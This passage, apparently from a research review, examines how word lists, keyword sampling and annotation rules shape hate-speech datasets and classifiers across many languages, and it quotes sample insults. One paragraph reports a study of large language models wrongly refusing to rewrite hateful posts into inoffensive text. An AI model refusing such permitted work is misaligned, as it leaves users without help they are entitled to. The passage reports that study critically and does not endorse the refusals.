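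Three native speakers per language labelled the tweets, starting with a trial of 100. If their agreement was below 0.6 on a version of kappa for three or more annotators, the researchers retrained them and gave them another 100. The final datasets have 4,467 tweets in Hausa, 4,042 in Yoruba and 3,856 in Igbo. The best classifiers labelled 85% of test tweets correctly in Hausa and Yoruba and 90% in Igbo, but very few of the tweets are hateful, so a classifier could miss most of those and still score that well.

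Muhammad and colleagues had the same shortage when they built *AfriHate*, their collection in 15 African languages. Early searches in Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin found little hate, so they asked native speakers for hateful, abusive or controversial terms. They also got social media influencers to ask their followers to submit words through an anonymous form. This gave them a broader vocabulary, which they attributed to the followers' varied backgrounds. They took other terms from ready-made lists, including Hatebase, and native speakers edited the results. Influencers may well have reached many teenagers, but the researchers did not report the contributors' ages.

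Hateful tweets were hard to find even with more keywords. The project used 36 hateful and 149 abusive keywords for Hausa, and 343 of the 6,644 tweets in the final Hausa dataset, or 5%, are hateful. The 5% figure overstates how well the keywords worked, because annotators had first picked out tweets that seemed hateful or abusive from the search results. They did this in eight of the languages. The project used 36 keywords for Swahili, and the Swahili dataset has 3,974 hateful tweets, but some of its data came from earlier collections.

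The shortage of hateful tweets affected the classifiers. In Yoruba, only 150 of 4,879 tweets were hateful. Muhammad and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. A classifier trained on the Yoruba tweets alone scored 7 on hateful tweets, compared with 84 on abusive ones.

*AfriHate* also gives a good reason to ask local people. Most of the hateful tweets in Amharic, Oromo and Tigrinya attacked people over politics, including about three quarters of those in Tigrinya. A foreign list of ethnic and religious slurs would be little help in finding these attacks, because the insults depend on local parties and conflicts.

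Local knowledge did not remove the regional ambiguity of words such as *aboki*. Muhammad and colleagues warned against using models built from their data to remove posts automatically. Because the risk of false positives is high, they wanted native or near-native speakers involved in any system that uses the data.

### Slang that adults overhear

Young people know insults that researchers have never heard, which is a reason both to ask them and to doubt lists of their words that adults supply. A chapter in *Violencia en la red* (edited by Vázquez Ramos and López Meraz, 2025) describes such a list from Mexico.

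The researchers put a survey inside free online courses aimed mainly at teachers. Between March 2023 and February 2025, 11,707 people answered, of whom 9,108 had a child or adolescent in their care and 2,076 were students aged 19 or under. The survey asked for three words or phrases that young people use, but did not ask for insults. After removing blanks and answers such as "I don't know", the researchers used ChatGPT to merge spelling variants, which left 4,694 terms. They also used it to propose a definition, tone and category for each term.

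They listed only about 70 terms as carrying some violent charge. Some are insults, such as *naco*, a snobbish word for someone with supposedly bad taste, and *manco* (literally "one-armed"), which gamers use for a bad player. But the list also includes "crush", "random", "stream", "LOL" and the laughing emoticon "XD", so using it as a seed list would bring in a great many harmless posts.

The researchers described the collection as a sample of terms that people, mostly adults, had heard children say, and acknowledged that the adults might have misunderstood the meanings. When the researchers did not know a term, they searched social media and asked ChatGPT. ChatGPT sometimes made things up, and it failed to group obvious variants, such as *wasap* and *waza* for WhatsApp. The published list does not separate the 2,076 students' answers from those of the adults, although the students' answers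 alone would make a substantial youth survey.

Some of the words will also date quickly. One of the most frequent phrases, *Ankara Messi*, is a joke on football commentary about Lionel Messi. "XD" was already giving way to emojis, but "LOL" has lasted since the early days of the internet. Because slang dates at different rates, repeating one of these surveys after a few years would give builders a better idea of how often to renew a list.

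### Insults between friends

Even when contributors understand every word, a list of insults cannot record whether a word is meant jokingly or cruelly. Friends insult each other affectionately, and the Mexican researchers gave the example of calling a partner *gordo* ("fat"), which can be cruel in other contexts.

Adam and colleagues tried to deal with this in Hausa by surveying 180 volunteers who used social media. About three quarters were men, 28% were aged 18 to 25, and none was under 18. The volunteers supplied examples of offensive language, which the researchers used to collect and label posts. They also gave their views on a subset of the labelled posts, including cases where the same abusive words were used playfully and seriously. Few of the collected posts were negative in tone, which the researchers took as a sign that people often used the abusive words less offensively. Still,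 they labelled posts with abusive words as offensive, so a classifier trained on the data would have trouble learning to distinguish playful uses from serious ones.

Teenagers and adults can also disagree about whether any harm occurred. Earlier research in English found that teenagers often saw "drama" where adults saw bullying. If teenagers supply the words and adults label the posts, the adults may mark ordinary teasing as harmful or overlook posts that hurt.

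### What young people found hurtful and adults did not

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!*, looked for that opposite mistake in Chinese. They recruited 66 people aged 13 to 21 (average 18.2). Only five were under 16; 26 were 16 to 18 and 35 were 19 to 21. Over 15 days, the participants used a small program called YouthLens to judge whether posts were toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion.

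The posts came from two sources. Participants contributed toxic messages they had received on any platform, public or private, and three of the researchers kept only the 1,794 that they, as adults, considered harmless. Each participant also judged 300 texts that adult annotators had labelled harmless in two public datasets. The participants found 3,298 of these texts toxic, or about one in six if all 66 finished the task.

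In total, there were 5,092 posts that young people found toxic and adults did not. The participants called 51% of them offensive language and 24% discrimination. They rated 60% as low risk, meaning unpleasant but unlikely to cause harm, and 7% as high risk.

The one-in-six figure does not prove a generation gap, because annotators of any age disagree. A new group of adults would also have found some of the 300 texts toxic, and without such a group for comparison, the study cannot show how much of the disagreement came from age. The adult view of the contributed messages came from only three people. Only five participants were under 16, so the results are limited evidence about younger teenagers.

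The contributed messages are more convincing because participants had actually received them. More than a third came from family, friends, partners or acquaintances. Li and colleagues illustrate this kind of remark with "You're too sensitive, you can't handle a bit of criticism" and "I never thought you'd turn out like this". Neither contains an insult, so a seed list would miss both, even if teenagers had helped to write it.

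To find out what made a post seem toxic, Li and colleagues compared 3,588 toxic posts with an equal number that both sides considered harmless. Older participants and young women were more likely to find a post toxic. Posts were also more likely to seem toxic if they were short or contained words such as "you" and "they", and less likely if they contained "I". Li and colleagues concluded that young people tolerate more from people they know than from strangers. This is hard to reconcile with their method, because all the harmless posts came from the public datasets, and they had coded every text from those datasets as coming from a stranger. Participants also rated toxic remarks from family as riskier, which is a more reliable finding because it compares only toxic posts.

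### How well models recognised these posts

Li and colleagues then tested whether existing systems could tell the toxic posts from harmless ones. The Perspective API, Google's widely used toxicity scorer, classified 44% of the posts correctly. Five smaller language models that they trained on the new data classified 57% to 61% correctly. One of these, MetaHateBERT, caught 99% of the toxic posts but was right only 57% of the time overall, because it flagged nearly everything. Flagging every post would have done just as well, so the small models had learned very little.

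They also asked five large language models to judge the posts. In one version they told each model about the young person's age and sex and about features of the text, such as who had sent it. They also trained the four models with downloadable weights further on the collected posts. The table gives the share of correct answers:

| Model | Plain question | With details about the person and text | After further training |
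|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61% | 68% | not trained |
| GLM-4 | 64% | 64% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5 | 54% | 66% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57% | 60% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1 | 50% | 57% | 63% |

GLM-4 had the best result, 73%, after further training. Showing GPT-4o a few examples raised its score to 70%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may score differently.

The toxic posts GPT-4o missed were mostly short and indirect, such as "Actually, everyone knows whether you've worked hard or not". It also flagged harmless jokes, opinions and outbursts of feeling. Extra information about young people made some models overestimate risk more often. GLM-4 rated 1,275 low-risk posts as medium or high risk when given this information, up from 1,170 with the plain question. A filter given information about the teenagers it protects could therefore remove more of their harmless conversations.

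### Role-play in schools

Much bullying among teenagers takes place in private chats, which researchers cannot normally see, so some researchers have asked pupils to act out these conversations instead of asking them for words. In 2018, three classes of pupils aged 12 and 13 in Italy took part in one such experiment on WhatsApp. The researchers labelled each participant's role, the kind of abuse, and whether an apparent insult was really a joke, none of which a word list includes.

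Ollagnier, Cabrio and colleagues (2022) adapted the method for France in *CyberAgressionAdo-v1*. Their volunteers were 142 pupils aged 16 to 18, 90 girls and 52 boys, at three high schools. A sociologist helped write scenarios about homophobia, obesity, religion or ethnicity, based on experiences French pupils had reported. In one, classmates share a photo of an overweight girl after a gym lesson. Five to seven people acted out each scenario for 45 minutes in an online chat, as bullies, their helpers, defenders of the victim or a peacemaker.

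The 19 conversations contain about 3,260 messages. Verbal abuse appears in 37% of them and hate speech in 7.5%. These shares don't show how common abuse is in real chats, because the researchers had told some pupils to be bullies. Name-calling made up only 19% of the abusive messages, while 38% were denigration, defined as harsh remarks meant to make the person feel bad. In one example, which contains no swear word or slur, a pupil tells the victim that the victim's country has no access to water, let alone schools. When pupils did use insults, they often abbreviated them or spelled them phonetically, and anyone building a list would want to include those forms.

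Ollagnier and colleagues could not guarantee that the conversations were realistic, but they argued that the scenarios came from real cases, that a fast group chat leaves little time to invent things, and that earlier research had found role-play better than interviews for capturing how people talk. These are good reasons to trust the wording and spelling, but weaker reasons to trust the behaviour, because the pupils knew that researchers were reading and teachers were in the room.

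The method also needs far more care than a public chatbot. Pupils under 18 needed a parent's consent. Young researchers outside the classroom played the victims so that no pupil had to, and a moderator followed every chat. Teachers could advise against giving a pupil a certain role, and a sociologist met the pupils a couple of weeks later to discuss what had happened. Li and colleagues also required a parent's or guardian's consent for participants under 18, and they offered support from social workers. GPLSI does not mention parental consent in its description of Fiero. The bot did not store names with the insults, and typing rude words at a machine is less upsetting than acting out bullying. However, 17,037 of the messages it collected came from users who said they were minors.

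## How listed words become labels, and the bias against swearing

A list of insults can be used to find posts, but a classifier learns from the labels on those posts. Ideally, an annotator reads each post and decides whether it is harmful. In practice, posts are often labeled harmful because they contain a listed word. Under the annotation guidelines, every post with a swear word may count as offensive, or software may label posts by matching them against the list. Annotators who read one slur after another may also start to judge posts differently. Any of these can produce profanity bias in the finished classifier.

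### A Danish complaint about pasta

For *Offensive Language and Hate Speech Detection for Danish*, a researcher and a supervisor first labelled the same 100 posts. Their Jaccard index, which is the number of labels they had in common divided by the number that either of them gave, was only 41.9%. Complete agreement would give 100%.

They traced most of the disagreement to guesses about context and to swearing in otherwise mild posts. In one post, the writer says that "they" should be sent home, not helped home, which sounds like an attack on immigrants, but the writer doesn't specify who "they" are. In another, somebody complains that it isn't his fault if she can't work out how to boil "fucking pasta".

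The revised guidelines required annotators to ignore any context outside the post and to mark every post containing profanity as offensive. The pasta complaint therefore counts as offensive and the post about sending people home does not, which is probably the opposite of what anyone worried about hate speech would want.

The researcher then labelled the rest of the 3,600 comments alone, and nobody measured agreement again. Even perfect agreement on whether a post contains a swear word doesn't mean that two people agree on whether it hurts anyone.

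Of the 441 offensive comments in the finished dataset, 189 (43%) had no clear target. These included insults with no clear addressee, such as "stupid pig", as well as plain swearing. The best Danish classifier caught about 45 of the 89 offensive comments in the test set and wrongly flagged about 55 of the 632 others, which gives a precision of 45% and a false positive rate of 8.7%. These figures treat a flag on the pasta complaint as correct. If the classifier caught targeted and untargeted offensive comments at the same rate, only about 24 of its roughly 100 flags were on offensive comments aimed at someone or something.

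The researchers concluded that the classifier relied too much on individual keywords. They also tested a classifier on English tweets labelled under a similar scheme. It flagged "Are you fucking serious?" and "Fuck I cried in this scene", which the English annotators had marked harmless. The researchers judged the classifier correct, because the human labels were wrong under the guidelines. The classifier also tended to flag longer posts, possibly because they are more likely to contain a swear word.

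### Asking about words or asking about harm

The Danish rule replaces a judgement ("is this offensive?") with a factual question ("does this contain profanity?"). *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of such a replacement using 2,000 English comments and a set of invented forum rules. For each comment, twenty people answered factual questions about three features, such as whether the comment contained obscene language. If someone reported any of the three, the researchers counted that as a judgement that the comment broke the rules. Another twenty people read the rules and judged directly whether the comment broke them.

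The two methods should logically give the same answer, but the factual questions led to more violation labels. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for comments and larger for some of the images in the same study. One explanation is that people give the benefit of the doubt when they know they are accusing someone of breaking a rule.

Balagopalan and colleagues then trained classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against the direct judgements. The classifiers trained on the factual labels had a higher false positive rate. For comments, training on direct judgements instead improved accuracy by about 5.5%, although results varied considerably between training runs. The experiment did not isolate profanity from the other features, but it is good evidence that a rule like the Danish one makes a classifier harsher than the people whose judgement it is supposed to copy.

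### Matching a list against 33,422 Spanish comments

Software can also attach labels without human annotators. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues used SHARE, their list of insults and swear words from a chatbot, to automatically mark every match in an existing collection of comments as an offensive term. The comments already had human labels, so the resulting dataset, OffendES_spans, can be used to check how well a listed word predicts an offensive comment.

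The human labels came from *OffendES*, by Plaza-del-Arco, Montejo-Ráez and colleagues (2021), who collected about 284,000 comments on posts by 12 controversial Spanish influencers on YouTube, Instagram and Twitter. To get enough offensive material, they selected all 23,788 comments that contained a word from any of five earlier lexicons. They added 36,212 others, chosen to bring in as much new vocabulary as possible. Crowdworkers in Spain labelled the comments, with three annotators for most of them.

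In the three-annotator part, 33,422 comments received a label that at least two annotators agreed on. SHARE matched 11,035 of them:

| Human label | Contains a listed term | Contains none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 3,742 | 785 | 4,527 |
| Non-offensive | 7,293 | 21,602 | 28,895 |
| Total | 11,035 | 22,387 | 33,422 |

If a builder had no human labels and treated every match as an offensive comment, precision would be 34% (3,742 of 11,035), so about two of every three positive labels would be wrong. Recall would be 83% (3,742 of 4,527), but the false positive rate would be 25% (7,293 of 28,895).

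These rates apply only to this sample. The 83% is probably too high for influencer comments in general, because the researchers selected every comment with a word from the earlier lexicons but only about 14% of the rest, so the sample underrepresents offensive comments without a familiar insult. The table also omits 11,529 comments on which the three annotators could not settle on a label, and these are presumably among the hardest to classify.

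### Why "bad" and "crazy" cause so many matches

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues pointed out that the non-offensive class is much larger and includes comments with swear words. But swearing can explain only part of the result. The three-annotator data contains 2,470 comments that annotators labelled non-offensive but containing expletives. Even if SHARE matched all of them, the other 4,823 of its 7,293 false matches (66%) would be in comments that annotators considered free of both offence and expletives.

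The most frequent matches suggest what happened. The top three were the swear words *mierda* ("shit"), *puto* and *puta*. *Mala* and *malo*, the feminine and masculine forms of "bad", came next, with 952 matches between them. *Loca* ("crazy") had 341 and *falsa* ("false") had 239. Someone who types *mala* to a chatbot that invites insults plainly means it as an insult, and an annotator who sees the word alone can reasonably accept it as one. But in a comment, *mala* may be part of *mala suerte* ("bad luck"), and *loca* can describe a wild party or someone who is crazy about a song.

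A word can also match for reasons specific to the collection. *Pringada* ("sucker") had 440 matches, and one of the most discussed influencers in the collection uses the name "soyunapringada", or "I'm a sucker". Some of those matches may be viewers addressing her. The published counts do not separate each word's matches into offensive and harmless comments, so the exact contribution of any one word is unknown.

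Phrases should be less ambiguous than single words, since *mala persona* ("bad person") is harder to misread than *mala*. Although 42% of the entries in SHARE are phrases of two or three words, people rarely repeated them in these comments, and 94% of the matches were single words.

### What a score of 91% measured

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues trained BETO, a language model for Spanish, to find the terms that SHARE had marked. It reached an F1 score of 91%, which they took as evidence that it detects offensive terms well. However, the correct answers in this test were the list's own matches, so a simple search with the list would score 100%. A model would gain points for marking *mala* in the Spanish for "bad luck" and lose points for correctly ignoring it.

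The model did mark some words that were not in SHARE, including *pendejasito* ("little asshole"), so it had learned more than a fixed set of words. But another of these words was *aburrida* ("boring"), an ordinary adjective like *mala*. Whether marking such words is useful depends on how people use them, which the test did not measure.

When the researchers trained the same kind of model on the human labels instead, its F1 score for offensive comments was 63%. The list and this classifier make very different errors:

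| Method | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating every SHARE match as offensive | 34% | 83% | 25% |
| BETO trained on human labels | 68% | 58% | 5% |

The classifier's figures come from a test set of 5% of the comments, so the comparison is approximate. The classifier wrongly flagged about a fifth as many harmless comments as the list did, but it missed far more offensive ones. A builder could catch more of those by lowering the classifier's threshold; a plain list has no threshold, though a builder can remove words from it.

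### Sinhala words that are sometimes offensive

The problem also occurs in languages other than Spanish and with words that weren't collected by a chatbot. Ranasinghe, Anuradha and colleagues (2022) built SOLD, a dataset of 10,000 tweets in Sinhala, a language of Sri Lanka with over 17 million speakers. They searched Twitter mostly with words that often appear in offensive tweets, and three native speakers labelled each result. About 42% of the tweets were offensive.

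They also published the share of offensive tweets for each of 35 search words. It was between 30% and 50% for 18 of the words, higher for nine and lower for eight:

| Search word, in translation | Offensive tweets |
|---|---|
| "you" (the highest of several forms) | 79% |
| "foolish" | 75% |
| "bitch" | 67% |
| "cow" | 60% |
| "woman" | 45% |
| "dog" | 40% |
| "crazy" | 34% |
| "ugly" | 22% |
| "wow" | 12% |

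The guidelines, like the Danish ones, counted any profanity as offensive, yet annotators judged a third of the tweets containing the word for "bitch" harmless. Two forms of "you" predicted offence better than that word did, at 79% and 72%. This makes the list hard to reuse, since a pronoun that is common in quarrels in one set of tweets will also appear in plenty of ordinary conversation elsewhere.

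Ranasinghe and colleagues concluded that a keyword rule would not work well on this dataset. Their best classifier, trained on the human labels, had 80% precision and recall on offensive tweets and wrongly flagged 13% of the others. The word search had found most of these tweets, so the rates may differ on everyday Sinhala posts.

### Reading one slur after another

Even when people label every post and the guidelines let them use their judgement, the sample could influence them. An annotator working through the results of a slur search sees insults in post after post, and may begin to treat the insult itself as the sign of an offensive post. Just as plausibly, mild swearing may start to look harmless beside the slurs, and the annotator would then mark fewer posts as offensive. The evidence for either effect is indirect.

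The closest experiment, *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), varied the layout of the labelling task. It gave annotators English tweets from the 2017 dataset that Davidson and colleagues had built with Hatebase terms. Some annotators chose between hate speech, offensive language and neither on a single screen. Others answered separate questions about hate and offence, in varying order, or judged all their tweets for hate before judging them for offence. The layout affected how well models trained on the labels performed. If the order of two questions can matter, the surrounding posts could plausibly matter too, but the experiment did not vary how many of those posts contained slurs.

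The organisers of a 2020 competition took a precaution against this kind of bias. *Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020* (2021) reports that the students who labelled its Hindi, German and English tweets did not know how the organisers had collected them. This keeps annotators from assuming that a post must be bad because a search found it, though they can still notice that the posts are full of insults.

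An inexpensive direct test would have two groups label the same mild posts, with one group seeing them among randomly sampled posts and the other among posts found by searching for slurs. Any difference between the groups' labels would measure how much the surrounding posts affect labeling.

### Giving swearing its own label

Annotators can avoid much of this bias if their guidelines include a class for harmless swearing. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues created the class "non-offensive, but with expletive language" for comments such as *eres la puta ama* ("you're the fucking boss"), a compliment that would count as offensive under the Danish rule.

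All three annotators agreed on only 46% of the comments in this class, compared with 80% of the plainly non-offensive ones. They also confused the class with one for insults aimed at things such as organisations and places, so the researchers merged the two. The merged label therefore covers some abuse of companies and events as well as friendly swearing.

A classifier could partly learn the distinction. In a four-class test, BETO correctly identified 79% of the comments labelled as non-offensive with expletives, and 58% of the comments it put in that class belonged there. The researchers did not train a second version with all the swearing labelled offensive, so the experiment does not show how many false positives the extra class prevents.

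*When a Language Question Is at Stake* (2023) went further by labelling the language and the sense of Ukrainian tweets separately, each as offensive or neutral, which gives four classes. Under this scheme, the Danish pasta complaint would have offensive language and a neutral sense, while the Danish post about sending people home, if it means immigrants, would have neutral language and an offensive sense. But the researchers trained their models on only 300 manually labelled tweets, which is very few for learning four classes.

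A simpler option is to keep swearing in the offensive class but separate that class from hate speech, as Tonneau and colleagues did in *HateDay*. The training data for a classifier that detects only hate speech then includes swearing among the non-hateful examples. Merging the two classes to get more positive examples removes this benefit.

### How often a classifier flags harmless swearing

A classifier can make errors even when its training data was labelled carefully. *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) provides functional tests in ten languages. Each test is a set of short cases that checks one ability. One set contains swearing that is not hateful, such as a Portuguese remark that the weather is *f\*da* today. Another contains abuse of an individual that is offensive but not hate speech.

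They tested a multilingual classifier that they had trained on human-labelled Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets. The table gives the share of each set that it wrongly flagged as hate speech:

| Language | Non-hateful swearing | Abuse of an individual |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 43% | 59% |
| Arabic | 39% | 44% |
| Mandarin | 26% | 48% |
| French | 23% | 28% |
| Italian | 21% | 40% |
| Portuguese | 21% | 45% |
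| Dutch | 9% | 34% |
| German | 9% | 32% |
| Polish | 8% | 9% |
| Spanish | 1% | 8% |

The classifier had no hate speech examples to learn from in Hindi, Arabic, Dutch, German or Polish, yet its errors on swearing were worst in Hindi and Arabic, and it did well in the other three. Röttger and colleagues noted that it predicted hate too readily in Hindi and Arabic in general, so the swear words may not account for all of the 43% and 39% error rates. The set does not include the same sentences without the swear words, so it cannot separate the two causes.

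The Spanish result was excellent, but the classifier tended not to flag anything in Spanish, and it missed 57% of the hateful statements that used a slur. Still, harmless swearing was the only kind of non-hateful case on which it did better than chance in all ten languages, so it had evidently learned something about how people use swear words. It was more likely to mistake a personal insult for hate speech than to make that mistake with harmless swearing.

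Large language models may react more to meaning than to swear words. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) studied models that wrongly refused to rewrite hateful English posts in inoffensive language. Swear words appeared in about half of the refused posts from one dataset, 60% from another and 20% from a third. The study concluded that swearing mattered less than toxic meaning. These percentages are weak evidence unless they are compared with the share of all posts that contained swear words. If that share were 80% in the first dataset, for example, posts with swear words would have been refused less often than posts without them.

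### Word lists that take account of context

A builder who wants to keep a list can at least remove the words that are often harmless. *thaulab@EEUCA 2026* (2026) describes a system for detecting toxic messages in online games. The system adds a word to a category's list only if at least five training messages contain the word and at least 80% of those messages belong to that category. It uses the same threshold to find toxic words that its two language models had missed in languages such as Russian, Polish and Turkish.

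By this standard, none of the 35 Sinhala search words would qualify, though one form of "you" would come close at 79%. The minimum of five messages is too low. A word that is toxic only half the time has about a 19% chance of being toxic in at least four of five messages, so some ambiguous words will qualify.

Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026), in *Explain the Flag*, used a list to find words and a language model to judge them. They took terms marked as derogatory or offensive from Wiktionary, a dictionary written by volunteers, and kept only those that demean a group. This left 3,904 terms in English, 1,644 in French and 288 in Greek. Each entry describes both the harmless and offensive meanings of the term. The Greek word *αδελφή*, for example, can mean "sister" or "nun" but is also an insult for a gay man.

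When the system finds a listed term, the model reads the whole text along with the entry and decides whether the use is derogatory. Separately, the model looks for attacks on groups without using the list. The system flags a text if either check does. Liartis and colleagues tested it on 1,600 tweets, each labelled by three people, with Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025:

| Language | Method | Precision | Recall |
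|---|---|---|---|
| English | List, judged in context | 94% | 29% |
| English | Model without the list | 93% | 76% |
| English | Both | 92% | 89% |
| French | List, judged in context | 100% | 29% |
| French | Model without the list | 96% | 86% |
| French | Both | 96% | 91% |
| Greek | List, judged in context | 87% | 30% |
| Greek | Model without the list | 76% | 87% |
| Greek | Both | 75% | 92% |

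The list's precision in context is far above SHARE's 34%, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The list contains only terms that demean groups, and the researchers chose the tweets so that roughly half would be hateful, which raises precision. They also did not report how the list performed without the model, so the benefit of using context is unknown.

The list mainly helped the system find more hate speech. It could not reduce the model's false positives, because any text the model flagged stayed flagged regardless of the list check. With a smaller open model in English, adding the list raised recall from 78% to 82% but lowered precision from 87% to 82%. A builder who wanted fewer false positives could use the list's entries to inform the model's single decision, instead of using them as a second way to flag a text.

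In Greek, a quarter of the texts that the combined system flagged were harmless. Liartis and colleagues attributed this to the models' weaker ability to process Greek, but the data may also have contributed. Only some of the Greek tweets that earlier annotators had marked as offensive were hate speech under the new definition, so the Greek test set may have contained fewer hateful tweets. That would lower precision even if the models processed Greek well.

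## Tests of whether keyword sampling distorts the data, from 2019

By 2019, researchers had published dozens of harmful-speech datasets, and their classifiers scored well on many of them. In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) tested whether some of those scores came from how dataset builders chose the posts. They compared six English datasets, three built by boosted random sampling and three by topic sampling, which means picking subjects, search terms or pages that tend to attract abuse.

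### How boosted random sampling works

One of the six was a widely used set of English tweets by Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*. They built it in five steps:

1. They collected 32 million tweets over about ten days in spring 2017, from a feed that supplied 1% of Twitter's traffic.
2. They removed spam, retweets, tweets with almost no text and tweets in other languages.
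3. A program scored how negative each remaining tweet was and counted its offensive words, using Hatebase and a dictionary of swear words.
4. They drew 70,000 tweets at random, then added 10,000 that were strongly negative and contained at least one listed word.
5. They mixed the two groups and had five crowdworkers label each tweet as abusive, hateful, normal or spam.

The 10,000 added tweets are therefore a keyword sample with an extra condition. Founta and colleagues compared them with 10,000 of the random tweets to see what they contributed. The published percentages appear to be shares of the combined 20,000. If so, about 8% of the random tweets and 90% of the added ones were abusive or hateful, and the added tweets, all of which contain a listed word, supplied roughly 60% of the harmful examples in the full dataset.

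The method affects the harmless examples more, and nearly all of these come from ordinary traffic. A classifier trained on them learns from examples of people talking about football, religion and immigration without abusing anyone.

### Implicit abuse in six datasets

Wiegand and colleagues merged each dataset's labels into two, abusive and harmless, then trained and tested the same simple classifier on each dataset. They also counted the abusive posts that contained a word from a lexicon of abusive words. The abusive posts without one give a rough upper estimate of implicit abuse, such as a sexist stereotype in polite language. The table names each dataset by its source and first author. F1 is the average of the scores for abusive and harmless posts.

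| Dataset | Sampling | Posts | Abusive | Abusive posts without a lexicon word | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (Kaggle competition) | Boosted random | 312,737 | 9.6% | 23% | 88.2 |
| Twitter (Founta) | Boosted random | 59,357 | 14.1% | 24% | 87.3 |
| Mixed (Razavi) | Boosted random | 1,525 | 31.9% | 35% | 83.3 |
| Mixed (Warner) | Topic | 3,438 | 14.3% | 49% | 71.8 |
| Twitter (Waseem) | Topic | 16,165 | 35.3% | 56% | 80.5 |
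| Facebook (Kumar) | Topic | 15,000 | 58.1% | 67% | 70.4 |

Topic sampling can find implicit abuse because its search terms, such as the name of a cooking show, do not have to be insults. The high shares in the last three rows therefore do not apply to lists of insults.

Implicit abuse is harder to detect, and the scores mostly fall as its share rises. The exception is the Twitter dataset by Waseem and Hovy, which scores 80.5 although more than half of its abuse appears to be implicit. It was also the most frequently used dataset in the field, so Wiegand and colleagues looked for the reason for its high score.

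### "Football" as a sign of abuse

They ranked the words in each Twitter dataset by how strongly they were associated with abusive posts. In the Founta dataset, the top ten were all swear words, insults or slurs. In the Waseem and Hovy dataset, the top ten included "commentator", "comedian", "football", "announcer" and "sport". Many of the tweets discussed whether women should commentate on football, and the dataset contained few harmless tweets about the sport to balance them.

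The other topic samples had similar problems. "CBS" and "Hollywood" were two of the best predictors of abuse in the Warner dataset, because some posts repeated the antisemitic claim that Jews control the American media. In the Facebook dataset, even common Arabic names, such as Nahid, were strongly associated with abuse.

Wiegand and colleagues tested the effect in practice by training a classifier on the Waseem and Hovy dataset and running it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. The classifier flagged 70% of them, but at most 5% were abusive, so its false positive rate was at least 68%.

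They then removed words from the dataset and trained and tested again. Without the 17 original search terms, the F1 score fell from 80.5 to 76.3. In a separate run without 25 harmless topic words, including "football" and "announcer", it fell to 74.7. These are moderate drops, but the 25 words made up only 0.2% of the vocabulary, and the researchers had looked for them only among the 100 most telling words, so other misleading words stayed in.

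The dataset also had an author bias. One account had written 99% of the racist tweets, and two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist ones. Two other research teams had reported better results after giving their classifiers information about authors, but had tested them only on this dataset.

A harder test is to train on one dataset and test on another, because accidental clues in the first are unlikely to work in the second. The classifier trained on Wikipedia comments scored 85.8 on the Founta tweets. The one trained on the Waseem and Hovy tweets scored only 60.9 on the Founta tweets, although both datasets came from Twitter. It scored no higher than 61.7 on any of the other five datasets.

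Some of these faults are fairly easy to reduce. Wiegand and colleagues suggested adding random posts that contain the misleading words and limiting the number of posts per author. According to Garg and colleagues, Arango and colleagues tried such a limit in 2019, allowing each author at most 250 harmful posts, and added harmful tweets from the dataset by Davidson and colleagues. The classifier trained on this data did much better on a dataset it had not seen. Garg and colleagues caution that the training and test data may have covered similar topics, which could explain part of the gain.

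### Both methods on the same posts

The six datasets come from different platforms, and their builders used different definitions and annotators as well as different sampling methods. The Wikipedia dataset is also about 20 times the size of the Facebook one. The comparison of all six therefore cannot show how much of the gap in scores came from topic sampling, though the football test is convincing evidence about one dataset.

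Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, tried to remove these differences by drawing both kinds of sample from the same English collection. They did this with two collections, the Wikipedia comments and 1.8 million posts from the commenting platform Civil Comments. They used a random draw in place of boosted random sampling, because the Wikipedia collection was already a boosted random sample and the other probably was too. For topic sampling, they drew posts containing words such as "immigration", "muslim" and "feminism", and in the larger collection they also tried the single word "Trump". Each sample had 20,000 posts, and they averaged the results of three samples per method.

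| Collection | Posts chosen by | Abusive | F1, abusive posts | F1, harmless posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Random draw | 9.5% | 65.6 | 97.1 |
| Wikipedia | Topic words | 6.2% | 52.0 | 97.7 |
| Civil Comments | Random draw | 8.1% | 33.7 | 96.2 |
| Civil Comments | Topic words | 9.3% | 28.9 | 95.6 |
| Civil Comments | "Trump" | 13.6% | 38.9 | 93.7 |

Razo and Kübler reported a difference of about one point between the two methods and concluded that the source of the text mattered more. That figure holds only for harmless posts. For abusive posts, topic sampling lowered the score by 13.6 points on Wikipedia and 4.9 on Civil Comments. The Wikipedia topic samples contained fewer abusive posts, which may explain some of the drop, but the Civil Comments topic samples contained more, and the score still fell.

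Their main conclusion still holds after this correction. With random draws, the abusive-post score was 32 points lower on Civil Comments than on Wikipedia, a much larger gap than either sampling effect. However, the two collections used different labelling schemes, so "source" here also includes how people labelled the posts.

They also questioned the lexicon behind the estimates of implicit abuse. Its extended version, which they say Wiegand and colleagues used, matched 77% of the harmless Wikipedia posts in their random sample. Three native speakers cut the lexicon's 551-word core to 151 words, removing words such as "aloof" and "gossip". With the shorter list, 64% of the abusive Wikipedia posts in the random sample contained a listed word, as did 65% in the topic sample. On Civil Comments, the figures were 32% and 39%. Topic sampling therefore did not increase the share of implicit abuse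 within either source.

Razo and Kübler drew all their posts from one collection, so they could isolate the effect of choosing posts by topic. But they trained and tested on the same kind of sample, so a classifier that had learned to flag every mention of immigration could have scored well. Wiegand and colleagues tested across datasets, which exposes such shortcuts, but their results also reflect differences in platform and definition. A better experiment would train one classifier on each kind of sample and test both on the same random posts.

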